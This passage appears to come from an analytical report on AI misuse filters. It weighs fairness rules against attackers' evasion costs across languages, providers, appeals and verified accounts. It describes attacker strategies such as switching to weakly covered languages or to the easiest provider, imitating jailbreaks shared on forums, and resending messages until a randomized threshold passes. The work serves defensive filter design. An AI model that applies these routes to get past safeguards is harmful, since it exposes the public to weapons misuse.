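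Luck affects what each attacker pays, so a price floor has to be defined as an average or a probability. Suppose the company wants attackers to spend at least $200 per success on average, and each attempt costs $1. If attempts are independent, at most 0.5% of them can succeed. Testers would need about 600 failures in a row to be 95% confident of that for one language, or 60,000 for 100 languages. A large company could afford this, but the result would cover only the attack methods the testers had tried.

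Each added route raises the probability that at least one has a serious weakness. If each of 100 languages had an independent 2% chance of such a weakness, that probability would be 87%.

An easy route is less useful to attackers if the model often misunderstands their requests, as Akinode and colleagues found in African languages. Attackers may then need several replies to get one they can use.

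### Switching between companies

Attackers can choose between providers in the same way. FAR.AI estimates that a first universal jailbreak typically costs $164 for Grok 4.5, $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and far more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker willing to use any of the four pays about $164, plus the cost of an account. Anthropic and OpenAI could double the cost of jailbreaking their models without affecting this attacker. If Grok's developer made Grok as expensive to jailbreak as those models, the attacker's cost would rise only to $393, because the attacker would switch to Gemini.

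Strong safeguards on the most capable model still matter when weaker models can't do what an attacker needs. The attacker then has to get past that model's safeguards, so its developer can't excuse poor ones by pointing to easier routes elsewhere.

Each company can set a floor only for its own routes, such as its languages, older models and verified accounts. An industry-wide floor would require an agreement or regulation that covers the provider that is easiest to jailbreak. Even that would not cover models whose weights anyone can download, since people can run them without a filter.

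Honest users can switch companies too. If one company wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question, she may get an answer from another in a minute, which keeps her burden low. The risk of losing users like her also gives companies a commercial reason to reduce false flags, and loosening the filter is the easiest way to do that.

### What each rule does for attackers and honest users

The next table compares five rules that a company might adopt.

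| Rule | Effect on attackers | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pass rates over all messages | No minimum cost | Can force extra false flags |
| Equal miss rates | Same chance on the first attempt, but later attempts may be much easier for one group | No limit on false flags |
| Equal false-flag rates | No minimum cost | Same chance of a wrongful block, but it may take one group longer to get past it |
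| Equal average burden | Same average cost, which may be low | Same average cost if the rule covers harmless messages separately |
| Minimum evasion cost on every route | Nobody pays less than the floor | No limit on false flags or burden |

Of these rules, only a price floor guarantees anything about attackers' costs. But it does nothing for honest users, and a company could meet it by blocking everything. A floor for harmful messages therefore needs to be combined with a ceiling on the burden for harmless ones in every group. Equal burdens among honest users would also be desirable, but a ceiling prevents a company from equalising burdens by making everyone worse off.

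On the credit data, Keswani and Celis constrained the burden gap only among borrowers who repaid their loans, the equivalent of honest users. The most accurate classifier that met the constraint had a gap of −0.03 points, so the two groups' burdens were almost equal. Its accuracy was 0.86, compared with a best accuracy of 0.88 without any constraint.

A floor on attackers' costs can conflict with a ceiling on honest users' costs when the same rewording works for both groups. Suppose the floor means that honest users also have to spend $200 to get past a wrongful block. Their average cost per harmless message is $4 if the filter wrongly blocks 2% of those messages, and 10 cents if it blocks 0.05%. To meet both limits, the company has to reduce wrongful blocks or give honest users a way past them that attackers can't use.

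### When groups send different shares of harmful messages

Equal pass rates also require a filter to make errors when groups send different proportions of harmful messages, even before anyone edits a message. Suppose 3% of group A's messages and 1% of group B's are harmful. A perfect filter would pass 97% of A's messages and 99% of B's, which violates parity.

| Pass rate for both groups | Harmful messages from A that pass | Harmless messages from B blocked | Total errors |
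|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 98% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 97% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

These are the fewest errors possible, because they assume a filter that distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly. For groups of equal size, the minimum is the number of messages per group times the difference between the groups' shares of harmful messages.

If the groups differ in size, the filter makes the fewest errors by misjudging the smaller group. Suppose B sends only 1,000 messages. Passing 97% of both groups' messages wrongly blocks 20 harmless messages from B, while passing 99% lets through 200 harmful ones from A. An owner who counts both errors equally would choose 97%, so all the errors caused by parity would fall on B.

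Suppose instead that A is the smaller group, with 1,000 messages to B's 10,000. Passing 99% of each group's messages now gives the fewest errors, but it lets through 20 of A's 30 harmful messages. If the groups are languages, the smaller language becomes an easy route for attackers from the larger one.

Requiring equal miss rates and equal false-flag rates doesn't force these errors, since a perfect filter meets both requirements. But with an imperfect filter, a block is stronger evidence of misuse in one group than in the other. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones in both groups of 10,000. It blocks 367 messages from A, of which 74% are harmful, and 189 from B, of which 48% are harmful. If the company suspends people whose messages it blocks, more than half of B's suspensions would be for harmless messages.

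Earlier work proved that equal error rates and equally informative decisions are generally incompatible when groups behave differently. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) studies this conflict in a model where people choose their behaviour in response to the classifier and the institution chooses how severe the consequences are. The institution first adds randomness to its decisions so that error rates match, then adjusts the consequences until both groups behave alike. Its decisions then have equal error rates and are equally informative for both groups.

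The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In the example, sending a harmful message raises the chance of a block from 1% to 90%. If the temptation to misuse the model were twice as strong throughout A as in B, the penalty for a blocked message would have to be twice as large in A as in B to equalise the harmful shares. Honest members of A whose messages the filter wrongly blocks would also face the larger penalty.

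This method works only if people give up the harmful behaviour. Penn and Patty point out that editing inputs to get past a classifier leaves the underlying behaviour unchanged, so the original conflict remains. A jailbreak is such an edit. If penalties depended on language, attackers could also write in the language with the lighter penalty.

### Costs that change in response to the filter

A company that tightens a filter may also change what evasion costs later. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a university that admits students two years in a row. The first year's admission rule affects how much it costs the next year's applicants to improve their test scores or add extracurricular activities without becoming better qualified. The university can predict this effect only within limits. Alhanouti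 and colleagues choose the first rule to do well over both years, even if costs change in the worst way they consider possible.

They compared this rule with one that ignored its effect on future costs, using simulated applicants based on real distributions of test scores and activities. Each figure is a total over two years, with 100 applicants per year.

| | Rule that ignores future costs | Rule that allows for them |
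|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 49.7 | 34.2 |
| Edits by unqualified applicants | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| Edits by qualified applicants | 11.0 | 23.7 |

The rule that allowed for future costs cut unqualified applicants' edits by 62%, but more than doubled qualified applicants' edits. Nearly all the qualified applicants' edits came in the first year, while the gain in accuracy came in the second, when editing had become too costly for most people. Each year's applicants are different people, so qualified applicants in the first year did extra editing that made the university's decisions about the next year's applicants more accurate. A chatbot company that accepted more wrongful blocks now to discourage future attacks would make a similar trade.

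The result depends on how costs respond to the weight each feature gets. In the simulation, a feature can become cheaper to fake when the university gives it more weight. Alhanouti and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, in which test preparation got cheaper after US colleges made admission tests optional. For jailbreaks, the simulated pattern seems plausible, because people have more reason to build and share tools against a safeguard that many companies rely on. The test of the rule took its second-year costs from the same set of possibilities the rule was designed for, so it can't show how the rule would perform if that set were wrong.

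*Fair Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) requires equal pass rates in this kind of two-stage model. It reports trade-offs between fairness and resistance to gaming, with different degrees of resistance for advantaged and disadvantaged groups. So even a designer who anticipates changing costs can't assume that equal pass rates will protect equally against both groups' edits.

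### Fairness rules that users only partly know

A company that adopts a fairness rule also has to decide whether to publish it. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that full disclosure and full secrecy both do harm. Disclosure lets people with an advantage edit their inputs to exploit the rule, which can cause the fairness reversals that Estornell and colleagues found. When the rule is secret, people aim at the wrong threshold, so fewer qualified people pass and both groups spend more on editing.

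Their compromise is to publish a list of rules the classifier might be using, without saying which one it uses. The list might include equal pass rates, equal error rates and no fairness rule at all. People start by treating each possibility as equally likely and update their beliefs after each decision they receive. In tests on four datasets, including credit defaults and incomes, this approach led to smaller differences in pass rates than full disclosure did.

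The improvement may be temporary. Lv and colleagues prove that people eventually work out the true rule, and then know as much as if the company had published it, provided the decisions contain enough information to distinguish that rule from the other candidates. In one set of tests, the gap in pass rates rose from 0.182 after five rounds to 0.196 after forty, while the measure of how many qualified people passed rose from 0.561 to 0.597.

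For a misuse filter, partial secrecy favours whoever sends the most messages. Suppose it takes 40 attempts of one minute each to learn the filter's rule. An attacker who then sends 200 harmful requests has spent an average of 12 seconds per request learning it. An honest user who runs into the filter only twice would have to spend 20 minutes per blocked message, and would probably give up. Secrecy would protect better if the company also limited blocked attempts per account, but attackers can open new accounts.

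### Treating similar messages alike

The rules so far compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that a fixed threshold can violate this requirement, because two people with almost identical inputs may spend very different amounts on editing. The proof assumes that the score changes at least in proportion to the input.

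Take the earlier filter with a threshold of 0.65, where group A pays 4 per unit of score and passing is worth 1. A sender whose message starts at 0.41 spends 0.96 and passes. A sender whose message starts at 0.39 would have to spend 1.04, so they spend nothing and stay blocked. If we count the full cost of passing, as Milli and colleagues do, the costs are 0.96 and 1.04, and the large difference in spending disappears, even though only the first message passes.

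Zuo and Khalili replace the fixed threshold with one drawn at random from a range. Individual fairness holds if no small part of the range is too likely, and they use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that satisfies this limit. A tighter limit spreads the threshold over a wider range, which usually causes more errors. If the threshold in the example is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75, the message at 0.41 passes 55% of the time at an average cost of 0.43, and the message at 0.39 passes 45% of the time at an average cost of 0.37.

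These figures assume that people learn their threshold before they edit, as Zuo and Khalili do when they calculate costs. But their procedure for using the classifier draws the threshold when it judges an input. If a chatbot filter did that for every message, an attacker could edit a message until it scored 0.56, where it passes one time in twenty, and resend it until it got through.

Treating similar inputs alike can also reduce the incentive to edit. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, measure how similar two inputs are by the cost *c* of changing one into the other. Suppose the probabilities that the two inputs pass never differ by more than *αc* + *β*. Then the most a person can gain by editing is

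(*α* − 1)*c* + *β*,

where passing is worth 1. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, no edit is worth its cost.

In the example, the probability of passing can therefore rise by at most 4 per unit of score, so it must rise from 0 to 1 over a range of at least 0.25. That still separates most harmful messages from most harmless ones. But if an attacker values passing at 4, the probability can rise by at most 1 per unit, which spreads the rise over the whole scale. The filter would still remove the incentive to edit, but a harmful message at 0.40 would pass 40% of the time unedited, and a harmless one at 0.60 would fail 40% of the time.

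Wu and colleagues study ways to make the random choices once and keep them, partly because people can defeat random decisions by trying repeatedly. Drawing one random threshold for everyone stops people from benefiting by resending the same message, but it is still a sharp cutoff that attackers can search for.

Another method gives similar inputs the same random draw most of the time. If an edit moves a message by 5% of the largest possible distance, the message gets a new draw 5% of the time. An attacker would need about 20 edits of that size to get one new draw. If the filter instead made an independent draw for each different text, changing a single letter would be enough. The method slightly weakens the guarantee that similar inputs are treated similarly.

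If a classifier must treat similar inputs alike, people also know to copy inputs that have passed. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model people who edit their inputs to resemble nearby examples that passed. The cost of an edit depends on both the classifier and the successful examples a person can see. Jailbreak forums supply such examples. Lv and colleagues prepare the classifier for this by training it on simulated imitation, randomly varying which successful examples each person can see.

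An individually fair filter can't separate attackers from honest users when they write the same words. If a nurse and a poisoner ask an identical question, the distance between their messages is zero, so the filter has to treat them alike. A company that wants to treat them differently needs information from outside the message.

### When the assumed costs are wrong

A price floor, a burden constraint and a smooth filter all depend on estimates of what edits cost. Keswani and Celis suggest estimating these costs by observing what people do after a rejection, and acknowledge that errors in the estimates would weaken their method. A chatbot company would find such behaviour difficult to observe, because many people reword a message before sending it and others leave after a block.

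Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst-case theorem ruled out a general guarantee for filters built on slightly wrong costs. They also studied a less contrived population, in which qualified and unqualified people's features follow two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread but different averages. Even there, a tiny error in the assumed costs can make the classifier little better than guessing when it uses many features.

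Errors in estimated cost matter most for the lowest-cost edits. Suppose passing is worth 1 and changing a feature costs 0.01 per unit. If the designer assumes 0.02, people can change the feature by 100 units instead of the expected 50. The same error of 0.01 is negligible when the true cost is 9.99 and the designer assumes 10. A company setting a price floor therefore needs its most careful estimates for the edits and routes that seem to cost least.

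Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose listing all the costs that seem plausible and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case performance across them. They intend this for settings where even one bad round could do serious harm, so it suits a filter against weapons misuse.

This caution would also burden honest users. In the running example, a threshold of 0.75 stops every harmful message from A if edits cost 4 per unit. If edits might cost as little as 3, the threshold has to rise to about 0.83. If they actually cost A's honest users 4, those users can raise a score by only 0.25, so the higher threshold also blocks those whose messages start between 0.50 and 0.58. The company could avoid blocking them by measuring attackers' costs more precisely.

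### Does cheaper evasion help cheats?

Keswani and Celis defend lowering evasion costs for a disadvantaged group, even though this seems to invite cheating. They argue that cheating is possible mainly because classifiers rely on noisy features, which predict the right decision only superficially. In their view, the presence of such features "does not warrant disparity in manipulation costs", especially if the features favour the majority. They add that a classifier can instead reward real improvement, in which case their method would give all groups an equal chance to improve.

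This is a good reply where the harm from cheating is modest. If rich applicants can raise their test scores with coaching, making coaching expensive for poor applicants doesn't fix the test's weakness and only determines who benefits from it. Equal access to coaching would at least stop the weakness from favouring one group.

The argument also holds in one respect for misuse, where a message's wording is a noisy feature because an attacker can change it without changing the message's purpose. High evasion costs in one group don't protect against misuse if attackers in other groups can evade the filter easily, so the disparity has no safety value.

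But the reply leaves open whether to equalise costs by lowering the high one or raising the low one. A lender can tolerate some cheating because each bad loan costs it a limited amount, but a single successful evasion of a weapons-misuse filter can harm many people who had no part in the exchange. Lowering one group's evasion cost also makes that route cheaper for attackers from every other group. In the language example, equality at $60 and equality at $200 both satisfy Keswani and Celis's principle, but only $200 is acceptable for a misuse filter.

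Real improvement is also harder to reward in a chatbot than at a university. A student who studies more becomes better qualified, and an exam can partly verify this. A user who says a question is for hospital training may be telling the truth, but an attacker can write the same explanation, so a filter that accepts explanations without checking them has added another noisy feature.

The principle is therefore sound for honest users, whose costs should be low and similar across groups. For attackers, it supports equal costs only if those costs are high, which a price floor already provides.

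### Remedies that separate honest users from attackers

Appeals can lower honest users' costs without opening a cheap route for attackers, if reviewers can tell the two groups apart. Suppose an appeal takes 10 minutes, each user's time is worth $30 an hour, and reviewers approve 80% of honest users' appeals and 5% of attackers' appeals. Each appeal then costs $5, so a successful one costs an honest user $6.25 on average and an attacker $100.

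The $100 is below the $200 floor, despite what looks like good separation, so attackers would stop rewording their messages and start appealing. To keep the floor, reviewers would have to approve no more than 2.5% of attackers' appeals, or the company would have to limit how often people can appeal. Appeals also take time to review, so they help a student writing a thesis more than a nurse with a patient waiting. If reviewers work only in English, speakers of other languages would have to pay for translation, which would recreate the gap the appeal was meant to remove.

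Verification can also separate the two, but each verified account gives attackers another route. If a stolen account costs $50 and opens every restricted subject, the floor is $50 whatever the main filter costs to evade. A company could reduce the damage by limiting each account to the subjects its owner works on, so that a toxicologist's stolen account wouldn't help with explosives.

Better coverage of weak languages is the only one of these remedies that requires nothing from honest users. Suppose each point of score costs $10 to gain. Harmful messages fall 20 points short of the threshold in English and only 6 in isiZulu, which gives the evasion costs of $200 and $60 in the language example. Raising the isiZulu threshold by 14 points would increase its evasion cost to $200. But a harmless isiZulu message that used to clear the threshold by 4 points would now fall 10 points short, so its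 author would have to spend $100 to get it through.

If the company instead retrains the filter so that harmful isiZulu messages score 14 points lower and harmless ones score the same, the evasion cost for attackers again rises to $200, with no new burden on honest speakers. Real retraining would probably fall between these two cases. To limit new false flags, the training data would need harmless isiZulu examples as well as harmful ones, which is the remedy HaloGuard's developers used.

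Until enough training examples exist, a company could translate each message into English and run the English filter on the translation. This would bring the cost of evasion in isiZulu closer to the cost in English, but translation errors could hide a harmful request or make a harmless one look dangerous. Attackers could also look for wording that looks harmless once translated.

The language that most needs work to stop attackers may differ from the one that most needs work to avoid blocking honest users, as it did for four of the five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested. A company that starts with the languages that draw the most complaints about wrongful blocks could therefore leave the cheapest route for attackers open.
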